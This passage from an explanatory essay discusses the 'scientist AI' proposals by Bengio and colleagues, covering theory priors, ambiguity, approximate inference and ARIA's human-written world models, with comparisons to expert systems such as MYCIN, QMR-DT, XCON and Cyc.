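A scientist AI could keep theories that use different categories and compare their predictions, so it wouldn't need a committee to decide whether a statue and its clay are the same object. In the 2026 paper, two causal models can also both be true if they have the same meaning but different wording, although the system would have to learn which models are equivalent.

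But the length of a theory depends on the language it is written in. If a language has no word for an important concept, every theory that uses the concept has to define it. A definition that adds ten bits makes the theory's prior about 1,000 times smaller. Seven independent observations that each favour the theory by three to one would outweigh this. The choice of language therefore matters little for common events but could matter a lot for a rare danger that barely appears in the data. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues called the choice of language an important question and left it open.

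Ordinary language also leaves some categories undefined. If a user asks whether there are two objects on the shelf, the answer depends on whether she counts the clay separately. Under the 2026 design, the Predictor should represent such ambiguity as uncertainty instead of confidently choosing one meaning. That is sensible, but an answer of 0.5 could mean either that the system doesn't know what is on the shelf or that it knows but the question is unclear. The user would have to ask further questions to tell which.

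A learned theory might also use categories that have no names. NEO's basic operations are symbols with no meaning fixed in advance, and each is defined by what it does to an observation. Baek and colleagues can describe operations such as moving or rotating an object, but a category learned from hospital records might not correspond to any word a doctor uses. Bengio and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring statements in natural language, but they still have to assume that the network uses familiar words with their usual meanings.

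### Cheap answers and cheap theories

QMR-DT's exact method became too slow to use when a patient had dozens of symptoms. A scientist AI would face far more combinations, so exact reasoning would be impractical. The AI's design is practical because its inference machine would do most of the computation during training and then answer quickly.

It is hard to know how accurate the quick answers are. QMR-DT's researchers could at least compare their approximations with exact answers for a few easier cases. According to the 2025 proposal, its training objective has a single best solution, so more computing power should bring the network closer to the correct probabilities. But this doesn't establish how close it will be after a given amount of training. The guarantee in the 2026 paper covers typical questions, so the Predictor could still be overconfident about an unusual one.

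Limited computing power would also affect which theories the system relies on. Bengio and colleagues give the example of quantum physics, whose equations are too hard to solve for large molecules. A system that tried to use them would predict badly, so it would come to use the approximate theories of chemistry instead, as scientists do with good reason. But an approximate theory, like the shortcut for weak acids in Project Halo's exam, is reliable only under certain conditions. A scientist AI would have to learn where each shortcut fails as well as how to use it.

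### The reason for the tetracycline rule

MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to young children left out the reason, that the drug discolours their teeth. A scientist AI is supposed to look for causes, but it may also leave out the reason if its training data contain only doctors' prescriptions. The rule alone predicts those prescriptions as well as an account of how the drug collects in growing teeth, and the prior favours the rule because it is shorter.

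Data from dentists and animal experiments could reverse this. The account of growing teeth would explain the stains, the ages of the affected children and the doctors' caution, while the rule would explain only the caution. The scientist AI therefore has an advantage over MYCIN, but only if its data include the effects of the missing cause. With hospital records alone, it might, like MYCIN, prescribe well but be unable to identify when its rules should be broken.

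Some theories might not be readable at all. The 2025 proposal would allow a theory to include the numerical settings of a specialised predictor when the system can't find a simpler explanation. Bengio and colleagues call this a last resort and expect the preference for short theories to discourage it. They also acknowledge in the 2026 paper that the network could contain knowledge it can't express in statements. Penalising inconsistent probabilities makes a false explanation harder to maintain, but it can't reveal a reason that never appears in any explanation.

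### Asking people to help

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), one of the funders thanked in the 2026 paper, planned for people to help write the formal world models in its Safeguarded AI programme instead of leaving this to training. This brings back much of the authoring work, and someone has to update the model when the world changes. But the people who wrote an assumption can say why they included it, and an engineer can change it directly.

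The method should work best where XCON did, in a limited system whose parts people already understand. A formal model of a refrigerator could include its temperature limits and what happens when the power fails. Worden argues that a world model meant to control AI also has to cover people, because the unforeseen effects of AI are as much social as physical. For a picnic, the model would have to cover whether the guests believe a warning about the salad and what they eat instead. Writing such knowledge formally is close to what Cyc's staff spent forty years doing.
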